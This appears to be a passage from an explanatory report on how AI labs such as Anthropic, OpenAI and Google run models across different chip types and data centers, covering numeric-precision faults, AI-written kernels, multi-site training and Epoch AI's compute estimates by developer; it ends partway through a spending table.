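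Number formats can change a model's answers. Computers round numbers after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. According to PyTorch's documentation, most models train equally well with TF32, a format that speeds up 32-bit matrix multiplication on Nvidia chips by keeping fewer digits. AMD's MI350X has no hardware for TF32 and has to imitate it, which is slower. Google designed the matrix units in its TPUs around a 16-bit format, according to another PyTorch guide. Engineers therefore have to check that a model still gives good answers on each chip.

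### Memory, connections and layout

The best way to split a model across chips depends on how much memory each chip has and how the chips are connected. The figures below for Google's and Amazon's chips come from the companies' specifications.

| | Nvidia B200 | Google TPUv7 | Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 180 GB | 192 GB | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
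| Fast connections | Switches | Direct links to neighbors in a grid | Direct links to neighbors in a grid | Switches |

Qwen3.5, an openly available Chinese model, has 397 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 397 gigabytes. They would fit on three B200s, three TPUv7s or three Trainium3s, but would need five Trainium2s. Engineers usually choose a power of two so that the matrices divide evenly, so they would use four of any of the first three chips, or eight Trainium2s. Two of AMD's MI355Xs would be enough, since each has 288 gigabytes.

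Splitting a matrix across more chips makes them exchange partial results more often. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested Qwen3.5 on the MI355X in *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference*. The first test, in February 2026, split the model across eight chips, and later tests used two or four.

The connections between chips also affect how a model is laid out across them. Qwen3.5 has 512 sub-networks, called "experts", and sends each token (a word or part of one) to only a few of them. If the experts are on different chips, many chips have to exchange data at once. With switches, any chip in the group can reach any other equally fast. In a grid, data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between, so engineers try to keep most of the traffic between neighbors.

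The next generation will need new layouts again. A rack of AMD's Helios system has 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of memory, 50 percent more than Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). That is about 430 gigabytes per GPU, more than twice a B200's memory.

### The faults of August 2025

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults and denied that the company ever lowers quality because of high demand or server load.

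| Fault | Dates | Requests affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 | Corrected September 4, rollout complete by September 18 |
| Corrupted output on TPU servers | August 25 to September 2 | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, and to Sonnet 4 throughout | Rolled back September 2 |
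| Compiler fault in token selection on TPUs | From August 25 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and probably some to other models | Rolled back, then replaced with a different method |

The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. At the end of August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among servers made the error much more common.

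The corrupted output came from a badly configured speed optimization on TPU servers. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious errors.

The compiler fault was the hardest to trace. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software chooses among the most likely. Anthropic's code calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the XLA compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the program could then get different results for which token was most likely. Anthropic changed the code on August 25 to improve token selection, which exposed a separate bug in XLA's fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens.

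That method sometimes returned the wrong tokens on TPUs, though the same code worked on ordinary processors. Failures could depend on which operations ran before or after it and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method and did more of the arithmetic in 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency.

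Anthropic said the faults produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates" (InfoQ, 2025). One customer might see Chinese characters while another, whose requests ran on other chips, saw nothing wrong. The routing error affected fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests on Google's Vertex AI cloud service, so customers there had little to report. Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

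Using several kinds of chip made the diagnosis harder, but it did not cause all of the trouble. The routing error could have happened on identical chips. Having several platforms also limited the damage, because the corrupted output did not affect Claude on other companies' clouds. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes users' complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes to the product itself.

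### Choosing a chip for each job

Anthropic's IPO filing describes a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which work runs on which chips. Forlini reports that it covers Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs across several clouds, and took "years of significant investment to build". Such software could, for example, send long documents to chips with plenty of memory and overnight tests to whichever chips are cheapest that day.

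Anthropic says the system lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. Liang (2026), in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power*, sees the strategy as a threat to Nvidia's prices. But the orchestration layer can send work only to chips for which engineers have already prepared the software. The system's value therefore depends on how much of Anthropic's work can run well on more than one kind of chip. Anthropic's published description of the system gives no figure for that.

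According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has less experience with other chips because it still uses mostly Nvidia's. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* reports that by July 2026 OpenAI had been running "GPT-class workloads" on AMD's Helios racks for three months. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of infrastructure, expected to deploy the racks "at massive scale" from around the end of the year.

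OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a silicon wafer, is for inference. OpenAI also designed an inference chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026), OpenAI planned to install a small number of prototypes by the end of 2026 and expand between 2027 and 2029. OpenAI has published little about running its models on Trainium or TPUs, though it has a large contract for Trainium.

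### Serving is easier to move than training

A company can move inference to new chips gradually. It can prepare one copy of a model on them, compare its answers with those of the old copy, and send it a small share of users' requests. If something goes wrong, it can switch those requests back to the old copy.

Training is harder to move, and Zhang and colleagues give three reasons. Many chips have to work in step, which strains the network. Training also needs extra kernels to calculate how each parameter should change and make the changes. And researchers try many versions of a model before settling on one, so engineers can't tune the software for each. Meta, where most of the team works, began using AMD GPUs for inference in 2024 and now has hundreds of thousands of them. It didn't report on large-scale training with them until October 2026.

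A new model design can also undo earlier work. When AMD prepared its MI355X chip to train DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model released in April 2026, several features of the model's design broke assumptions in the standard training code. A lab that often changes its model designs has to keep adapting its training software for every kind of chip it uses.

Most of Anthropic's computing bill is for work that is harder to move between kinds of chip. Of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third went on serving customers and most went on research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). However, some research is technically close to serving. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many answers and learns from their scores, and a lab can generate the answers on one kind of chip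 and update the model on another.

### How well models run after a move

Zhang and colleagues provide the best public measurements of a large training system moved from one kind of chip to another. They moved Meta's recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, from Nvidia's B200 to AMD's MI350X. The two chips have nearly the same peak speed and memory bandwidth. After tuning, the AMD chips trained the models 1 percent faster on average than the Nvidia chips. But the tuned version was up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port, so a company that only translated its code could lose up to a third of the speed.

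Part of the improvement came from changing the models to suit the chip. The MI350X has 1.6 times as much memory as the B200, so the engineers processed more examples at once and stored results they would otherwise have recalculated. These and related changes made training 20 percent faster.

The AMD chips also had more power available. Meta set their limit at 1,000 watts but capped the B200s at 750 instead of the usual 1,000 so that air cooling would be enough. If both ran at their limits, the AMD chips did about 24 percent less work per watt. That difference would matter to a lab that rents by the gigawatt. The study may also be a poor guide to models like Claude, because recommendation models use a wider variety of calculations. Meta has trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but has not published their performance.

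For inference, software can matter far more than the chip's peak speed. In SemiAnalysis' tests of Qwen3.5, the output of each MI355X rose by up to 19 times between February and May 2026 because AMD's engineers had improved the software. The chips' H100e did not change. Much of the gain presumably came from a poor starting point, but a customer who rented the chips in February would have paid for computing power it could barely use.

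### Kernels written by AI

Writing kernels by hand has been a large part of the work of moving between chips, and AI models can now write many of them. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that plans a TPU kernel, writes it, tests it on a real chip and uses the timings to improve it. Without feedback, the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced correct kernels for only 10 of 50 tasks, even with 100 independent tries at each. With feedback and five parallel attempts, the system got all 50 right and beat the standard compiler on 34. The average speedup was 1.62 times. On eight tasks for which human-written kernels existed, the AI's kernels were 2.32 times as fast as the original code, compared with 2.02 times for the human ones.

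The tests allowed numerical errors of up to 0.01 for most tasks and up to 0.1 for some. Engineers often accept errors that large in 16-bit arithmetic, but a rare fault like the one in token selection could pass such a test. So even after writing a good kernel, a lab still has to check the whole model under real traffic.

Other researchers have had similar success on different hardware. *KForge* (2026) describes a system that writes kernels for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple chips. The system beat Nvidia's own optimized software at running an OpenAI open-weight model on a B200. *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes using an AI agent to tune a kernel for Trainium, with constraints that human experts supplied.

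*一周末打通AMD全套适配* (李) reports that an engineer at Anthropic connected Claude to a rack of AMD's MI355Xs and left it to work over a weekend. By Monday, Claude had one of Anthropic's leading models running on the rack, and the model had become faster throughout the weekend. Anthropic's Tom Brown said the team had expected "a big project". *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) seems to describe the same work. It says the work took about three days, compared with up to 12 months without AI, and that Claude wrote almost all the kernels.

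That is a huge saving, but on only part of the job. Claude prepared one model for prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads a request before it starts to write. Anthropic would also need to move the writing stage, other models and its training software, and test them all on thousands of chips. SemiAnalysis thinks AMD is well placed for this kind of work because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so an AI can read and change them. Microsoft stopped buying AMD's AI chips after 2023, partly because the software was poor, but has since returned as a customer.

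### How much of a mixed fleet one urgent job can use

Suppose a lab has 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, about what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Half runs Trainium2 and half runs Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic's real fleet also included TPUs, which the example leaves out for simplicity. Epoch AI estimates 754 H100e per megawatt for Trainium2 and about 945 for a typical mix of Nvidia chips, so the lab has:

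700 MW × 754 ≈ 530,000 H100e of Trainium2

700 MW × 945 ≈ 660,000 H100e of Nvidia GPUs

The total is 1.19 million H100e. The lab now urgently needs to train a model with software that runs only on Nvidia GPUs. It is willing to pause all other research but has to keep serving its customers. Serving them takes 240,000 H100e of Nvidia chips and 120,000 H100e of Trainium2, about 30 percent of the fleet.

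If the lab only pauses research, it frees 420,000 H100e of Nvidia GPUs. It can free more by moving some of the serving to Trainium2. Suppose that half of the serving on Nvidia chips already has software for Trainium2, where it does 80 percent as much work per H100e. Replacing 120,000 H100e of Nvidia GPUs then takes:

120,000 ÷ 0.8 = 150,000 H100e of Trainium2

The lab has 410,000 H100e of Trainium2 free after pausing research on those chips, so it can easily make the switch. The urgent job gets 540,000 H100e, or 45 percent of the nominal total.

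| Serving that can move from Nvidia GPUs to Trainium2 | Available to the urgent job | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 420,000 H100e | 35% |
| Half | 540,000 H100e | 45% |
| All | 660,000 H100e | 55% |
| (If all chips were interchangeable) | 830,000 H100e | 70% |

The job may not be able to use even 540,000 H100e in a single run if the chips are at separate sites. The other 260,000 H100e of Trainium2 can go back to research that runs there, but they don't help the urgent job. Moving the rest of the serving would give the job another 120,000 H100e. If the move took a year of engineering, it would come too late, but if an AI could do it in a few days, the lab might well wait.

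## How large a single training run a rented fleet allows

A lab could rarely put all the chips it rents on one training run, even if they could all run the same software. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, but its largest known site, Project Rainier, held about 470,000. OpenAI's Abilene campus has 824 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts in total by the end of 2026, which would make Abilene about 15 percent of the fleet.

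### How often chips exchange results

To spread a synchronous run over many chips, engineers usually make several copies of the model and give each copy a different part of a large batch of text. This is called data parallelism. In each step, every copy computes gradients, which are numbers that indicate how to change each parameter. The chips then average the gradients, make the same change to every copy and start the next step.

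Each copy of a large model is spread over many chips, which exchange partial results in every layer. A single step can involve many millions of transfers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), and one late transfer can leave GPUs across the job idle. Engineers therefore keep the most frequent exchanges on the fastest links and send only gradients over the slow ones.

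The fastest links are inside a rack. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU in a rack of 72, and 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second between GPUs elsewhere on the site. The rack figure is Nvidia's and counts both directions, so links inside the rack are really about nine times as fast. Between cities, all the GPUs share one network. Lockwood's notes on *multicluster training* say Microsoft's carries up to 400 terabits per second. If 200,000 GPUs shared it equally, each would get 2 gigabits per second, 1/400 of its speed within the site.

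### Sending a trillion gradients between two cities

Suppose a lab trains a trillion-parameter model at two sites and stores each gradient in 2 bytes. Each site first averages the gradients from its own chips, so it sends only one set to the other site, however many chips it has. On a link that carries 10 terabits per second each way, the exchange takes:

1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 terabits

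16 terabits ÷ 10 terabits per second = 1.6 seconds

The distance itself matters little. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a signal would cross 700 miles in about 6 milliseconds.

How much a 1.6-second exchange slows training depends on the length of a step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that steps in a very large future run would take about 5 seconds. If the chips did nothing during the exchange, they would be idle for 24 percent of such a run, or 44 percent if steps took 2 seconds. A lab can make steps longer by using larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch improves the model very little.

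| Change to the 5-second example | Time per exchange | Share of the run spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 seconds | 24% |
| 1 byte per gradient | 0.8 seconds | 14% |
| Half a byte per gradient | 0.4 seconds | 7% |
| A 400-terabit link | 0.04 seconds | under 1% |
| One exchange every 100 steps | 1.6 seconds | 0.3% |

Chips calculate gradients one layer at a time, so they can hide much of the wait by sending finished gradients while they calculate the rest. The amount of data stays the same. Calculating gradients takes about two-thirds of the computation, or 3.3 seconds of a 5-second step, so nearly all of the exchange could happen during that time. In a 2-second step, the calculation takes only 1.3 seconds, and the chips would still have to wait for the exchange to finish.

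Compression makes the gradients less accurate, though software can save the rounding errors and add them to a later exchange. Exchanging less often has a larger effect on training. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that researchers have gone up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss in performance. But the loss grows with the number of separate groups of chips, and going from one group to eight hurt performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) looks for better ways to combine the copies, because simple averaging loses some of what each has learned.

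### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has built a network for training across distant sites. According to GeekWire, the company's Fairwater data center in Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and the next month Microsoft announced that it had linked Atlanta to a second Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away. Microsoft designed each site to connect hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs in a single network. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that land and power were easier to find in several places than in one.

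The two sites could exchange the trillion gradients in 0.04 seconds at the full 400 terabits per second. That speed is for Microsoft's whole network, so the route between Wisconsin and Atlanta may carry less.

Microsoft announced the link well before the Wisconsin site was ready. It finished its first data center there only in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Construction of a second had just started, according to Lehr's *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (2026). OpenAI has used Fairwater machines to train frontier models, but neither company has named a model trained across both sites. The link shows that Microsoft expects to need training runs that span both sites, but it isn't yet evidence that such runs work well at this distance.

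### Completed runs, tests and plans

Google trained frontier models across several data centers well before Microsoft built Fairwater. *Gemini* (2023) describes a synchronous run for Gemini Ultra that kept each copy of the model within one pod of closely connected TPUs and sent only the data-parallel exchange between pods. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with larger pods. Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. Google's software dropped the affected group of chips and resumed within tens of seconds, whereas previously it would have waited ten minutes or more for replacements.

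Google measures large training runs by goodput, the share of time in which training makes real progress. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports goodput of 93 percent for Gemini 2.5 and 97 percent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. So Google lost little productive time by spreading a very large run over several data centers. But Epoch AI describes the buildings used for Gemini 2.5 as near each other, and a network connecting data centers in different states may be less reliable.

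OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters in 2024. Lockwood's page *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, saying that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster". Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate that year, it had about 200,000 H100e in the middle of 2024, so the run took between a fifth and a half of the fleet. Epoch AI based its estimate on a Microsoft site in Arizona, so the clusters may have been close together.

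Over longer distances, the completed runs are much smaller. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In this version of DiLoCo, a site that fails or falls behind does not stop the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found that models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones, even with eight groups of chips. That is better than the earlier results for DiLoCo, but frontier models are probably at least a hundred times larger.

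| Run or plan | Sites | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, 2023 | Several data centers | Pods of 4,096 TPUs | Completed frontier model |
| GPT-4.5, 2024 | Several clusters, locations not public | 40,000–100,000 H100s (estimate) | Completed frontier model |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Several data centers near each other | Pods of 8,960 TPUs | Completed frontier model |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Two data centers 1,000 km apart | 340 billion parameters | Test |
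| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | Four US regions | 12 billion parameters | Completed research model |
| Fairwater | Wisconsin and Atlanta | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs per site | Linked, no joint run named |
| Google's Virgo network | Several sites | Over one million TPUs | Stated capability |
| Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design | 23 sites on 4,800 km of fiber | 72 trillion parameters | Feasibility study |

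Virgo, Google's newest data-center network, can connect 134,000 TPUs within one data center, according to *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026). Google Cloud says over a million TPUs can be connected across several sites, but it has not reported a training run of that size.

Epoch AI has published the most detailed public study of how large a training run spread across many data centers could be. Its design places data centers near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States and connects them in a ring, with 6,000 terabits per second between neighbors, 15 times the capacity of Microsoft's whole network. The sites could exchange gradients in about 220 milliseconds, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the buildings.

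The run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's older *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that moving data would start to limit runs beyond 2 × 10²⁸ operations, unless developers could use much larger batches. The newer study assumes they can, and uses batches of 1.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, used at most 63 million, according to its developer. If such large batches wasted much of the text, the steps would have to be shorter and the sites would spend more of their time exchanging gradients.

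OpenAI could do a very large run without a second site. If it used all of Abilene for 100 days and reached 30 percent of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI assumes for Fairwater, it would get:

1.02 million H100e × 1,979 trillion × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ operations

That is about ten times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known in 2025.

### Research, training and serving

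A lab can give a whole campus to one run only if it can spare those chips from other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on R&D, so inference's share rose from roughly a quarter to about half in a year.

Only a small part of the R&D money pays for the runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs probably account for a larger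 share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

The 10 percent is an average over a year. Training GPT-4.5 could take up to half of the fleet at a time because the run lasted only a few months. A lab planning a run of that size has to delay other research or wait for new chips.

Less is known about 2026. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of the year, so it gave research a larger share than OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 but has not published a breakdown. If the earlier proportions still held, half, or $25 billion, would go to R&D, and a tenth of that, $2.5 billion, to final runs. At the $1.20 per H100e-hour implied by the Oracle contract, $2.5 billion would rent about 870,000 H100e for 100 days, which is most of Abilene's capacity.

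### Why even the research share is hard to combine

Chips that a lab needs for its busiest hours of serving are idle at night, but a conventional synchronous run would have to stop and rearrange itself whenever they joined or left. Google tested whether Decoupled DiLoCo could use such chips. In one simulation, a 2-billion-parameter model had four times its usual computing power for half of the work. Decoupled DiLoCo finished training in 62 percent of the normal time, about the best possible, while a conventional run took 80 percent. With only a quarter more chips, the conventional run took longer than it would have without the extra chips, because adding and removing them took more time than they saved.

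Older chips can also hold back a synchronous run, as they reportedly did at Colossus 1. In another Google test, eight groups of chips from two TPU generations ran at different speeds. They made useful progress only 84 percent of the time when they waited for each other, and 100 percent when they did not. The model trained without waiting was about as good, but it too had only 2 billion parameters.

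Contracts restrict some capacity to serving models to users, such as OpenAI's Cerebras chips and the chips cloud partners use to host each lab's models. Epoch AI estimates that counting the partners' chips would add roughly 25 percent to each lab's total, but they would not increase the size of its largest training run.

Sharing a cluster with other tenants can further limit the size of a run. The Fairwater network serves Microsoft's own AI researchers and its Copilot products as well as OpenAI, so a joint run would need enough free chips at both sites at once. Free chips within a site can also be too scattered for one job to use. On Google's early TPU systems, a job that needed 128 chips had to wait for 128 idle chips next to each other. Google's newer pods use optical switches to connect 64-chip blocks that need not be adjacent, which makes it much easier to assemble a large group of free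 chips.

### Does the largest cluster decide who leads?

One view is that the lab with the largest cluster in one place will train the best model. Russinovich, Microsoft Azure's technology chief, argues that better AI needs "larger and larger infrastructure to train it". The companies' choices support this view, since they keep building gigawatt campuses and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find the power. Separate sites need permits from several governments and add network links that can fail. A future training method might also need too much communication to work between cities.

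The opposing view is that total research compute matters more, because labs use experiments to decide what to put into their final runs. Thousands of small experiments can run in different cities without exchanging data. A lab with one huge cluster and little else could do a very large run, but it would know less about how to do it well. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the largest run does not always produce the next leading model. However, it expected training runs to grow again with GPT-6, as OpenAI's supply of chips caught up.

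Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for total compute. The chips that generate the answers can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each new one. Sending a new version of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, to another city takes 0.8 seconds on a 10-terabit-per-second link and 80 seconds on a 100-gigabit-per-second one. The start-up Prime Intellect has trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, with answers from more than 800 machines connected over the internet. Generating the answers took four times as much compute as updating the model.

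Total research compute probably matters more to OpenAI now than the size of its largest cluster. If OpenAI kept its 2024 split of spending between experiments and final training runs, Abilene would already be about large enough for the final runs. A bigger campus would help only if OpenAI wanted to shift money from experiments to final runs. The largest cluster would matter more if labs began to plan pretraining runs several times larger than one campus can support. They would then depend on links between campuses like Fairwater's, which no lab has publicly shown to work for a frontier model across such a distance.

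## Epoch AI's count of compute by developer

No leading lab publishes a list of the chips it can use, so anyone comparing the labs' total compute has to estimate it. Epoch AI estimates it from power capacity, spending, chip sales and satellite images. It keeps two tallies. AI Chip Owners lists the world's AI chips by owner, and AI Chip Users, released in September 2026, estimates how much compute five American developers had for research, training and inference.

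### The same chips in both tallies

When a lab rents chips from a cloud company, the Owners tally lists them under the cloud company, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The Users tally lists the same chips under the lab.

| Chips at the end of 2025 | Compute | Owners tally | Users tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier, Indiana | About 470,000 H100e | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis | About 554,000 H100e | xAI | SpaceXAI (the same lab, renamed) |
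| Google's running chips that DeepMind does not use | About 1.8 million H100e | Google | Not counted, unless another of the five labs rents them |

The five labs had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The Owners tally of about 20 million already includes these under the names of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other owners, so adding the two figures would count the labs' compute twice.

It makes more sense to subtract DeepMind's compute from Google's total, for example, to see how much Google has for everything else. Even then the dates have to match, because the two tallies count chips at different times. The Owners tally mostly counts a chip when its maker records the sale, which can be when the chip reaches a server assembler, while the Users tally counts it only once it is running in a data center.

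Double counting can also happen within one tally. According to the *Changelog* (2026) for its Owners tally, Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. This inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5 percent, until Epoch AI corrected it in April 2026.

### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has published its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI still allows for rounding, a possible error in OpenAI's figure, and uncertainty about what the figure covers. It gives a 90 percent chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10 percent chance that it meant power for whole sites, in which case the computing equipment draws less than 1.9 gigawatts.

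Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo model and publishes every step of it. The model repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values for each uncertain number. Epoch AI reports the middle result as its estimate, with an interval that contains 90 percent of the results.

| Step | Middle value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power OpenAI published | 1,900 MW | – |
| Correction for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
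| Correction for the meaning of "power" | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Correction for errors in OpenAI's figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Compute | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

The last step depends on which chips OpenAI uses. Epoch AI assumes that nearly all of them were Nvidia's in 2025, that OpenAI keeps chips for several years, and that the chips it adds each year match what Nvidia was selling one or two quarters before. Suppose OpenAI adds 100 megawatts, of which 40 go to H100s and 60 to GB200s. With its share of the other IT equipment, an H100 draws 1,453 watts and a GB200 draws 2,090, so OpenAI gets:

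40 MW ÷ 1,453 W ≈ 27,500 H100s = 27,500 H100e

60 MW ÷ 2,090 W ≈ 28,700 GB200s × 2.53 ≈ 72,600 H100e

That is about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, close to what Epoch AI's totals imply for the capacity OpenAI added in 2025. OpenAI's whole fleet averages less, about 890, because it still includes older chips.

If OpenAI did mean whole sites, the total could be just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low, partly because OpenAI's spending suggests a higher number. Its reported cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. If it grew at a steady rate, OpenAI was spending about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that rate into chips using year-end rental prices and gets 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

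The two methods use different evidence, so their agreement makes the estimate much more believable. They agree less well for the end of 2024, for which the power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method gives 506,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI published the power figures itself, while the spending method requires a guess about how fast spending was rising in December.

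Two other documents are consistent with the estimate. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft. Those payments, nearly $17 billion, would include OpenAI's revenue share as well as compute, so a total cloud bill of $16.3 billion is plausible. Nvidia also told investors that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and the estimated 1.74 million is about 13 percent of that.

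### Anthropic: a figure from its rival

Anthropic has not published its power capacity, so Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor look small, and may not have known the true number. Epoch AI therefore uses a wide range, from about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, with a middle value of 1.377 gigawatts.

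It then estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used 52 percent of this power. They provide 754 H100e per megawatt, while Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs provide about 977. The average is 865, so Anthropic had:

1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising the share of Trainium2 from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate only from 1.30 million to 1.11 million. The estimate is far more sensitive to the power figure, since a 20 percent error there changes the result by 20 percent.

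Satellite images provide a minimum for Anthropic's computing power. Besides the 470,000 H100e at Project Rainier, Amazon has about 200,000 at a data center in Mississippi, which at least one analyst says is also for Anthropic. Together, the sites would give Anthropic up to 670,000 H100e of Trainium2, somewhat above Epoch AI's middle estimate of about 540,000 but within its range. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total of over a million H100e is plausible.

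### The spending method for 2024

Nobody has published a power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so Epoch AI uses spending instead. The news site The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Steady growth between those totals would mean a rate of about $4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes more of the growth came later in 2025, which lowers the rate to $3.58 billion a year.

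The price is also an estimate. One-year rentals of H100s cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips. Epoch AI uses $1.95:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The interval is 145,000 to 298,000. The middle estimates suggest that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7 times in 2025, but this growth rate is uncertain because Epoch AI estimated one year's compute from spending and the other's from power. If the memo overstated Anthropic's power, or if Anthropic paid less than $1.95 an hour in 2024, its compute grew more slowly.

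### What the IPO filing says about the memo

The memo's figure fits poorly with Anthropic's reported spending. Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025 but, according to the memo, ended the year with about 74 percent as much power. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that Anthropic's capacity grew mostly late in the year and that its chips were cheaper.

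Anthropic's IPO filing, released after Epoch AI's estimate, makes it possible to test the first of these. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives half-year figures from the filing, and Sacra's *Anthropic* gives totals for the first nine months of 2025 and 2026.

| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion |
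| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion |
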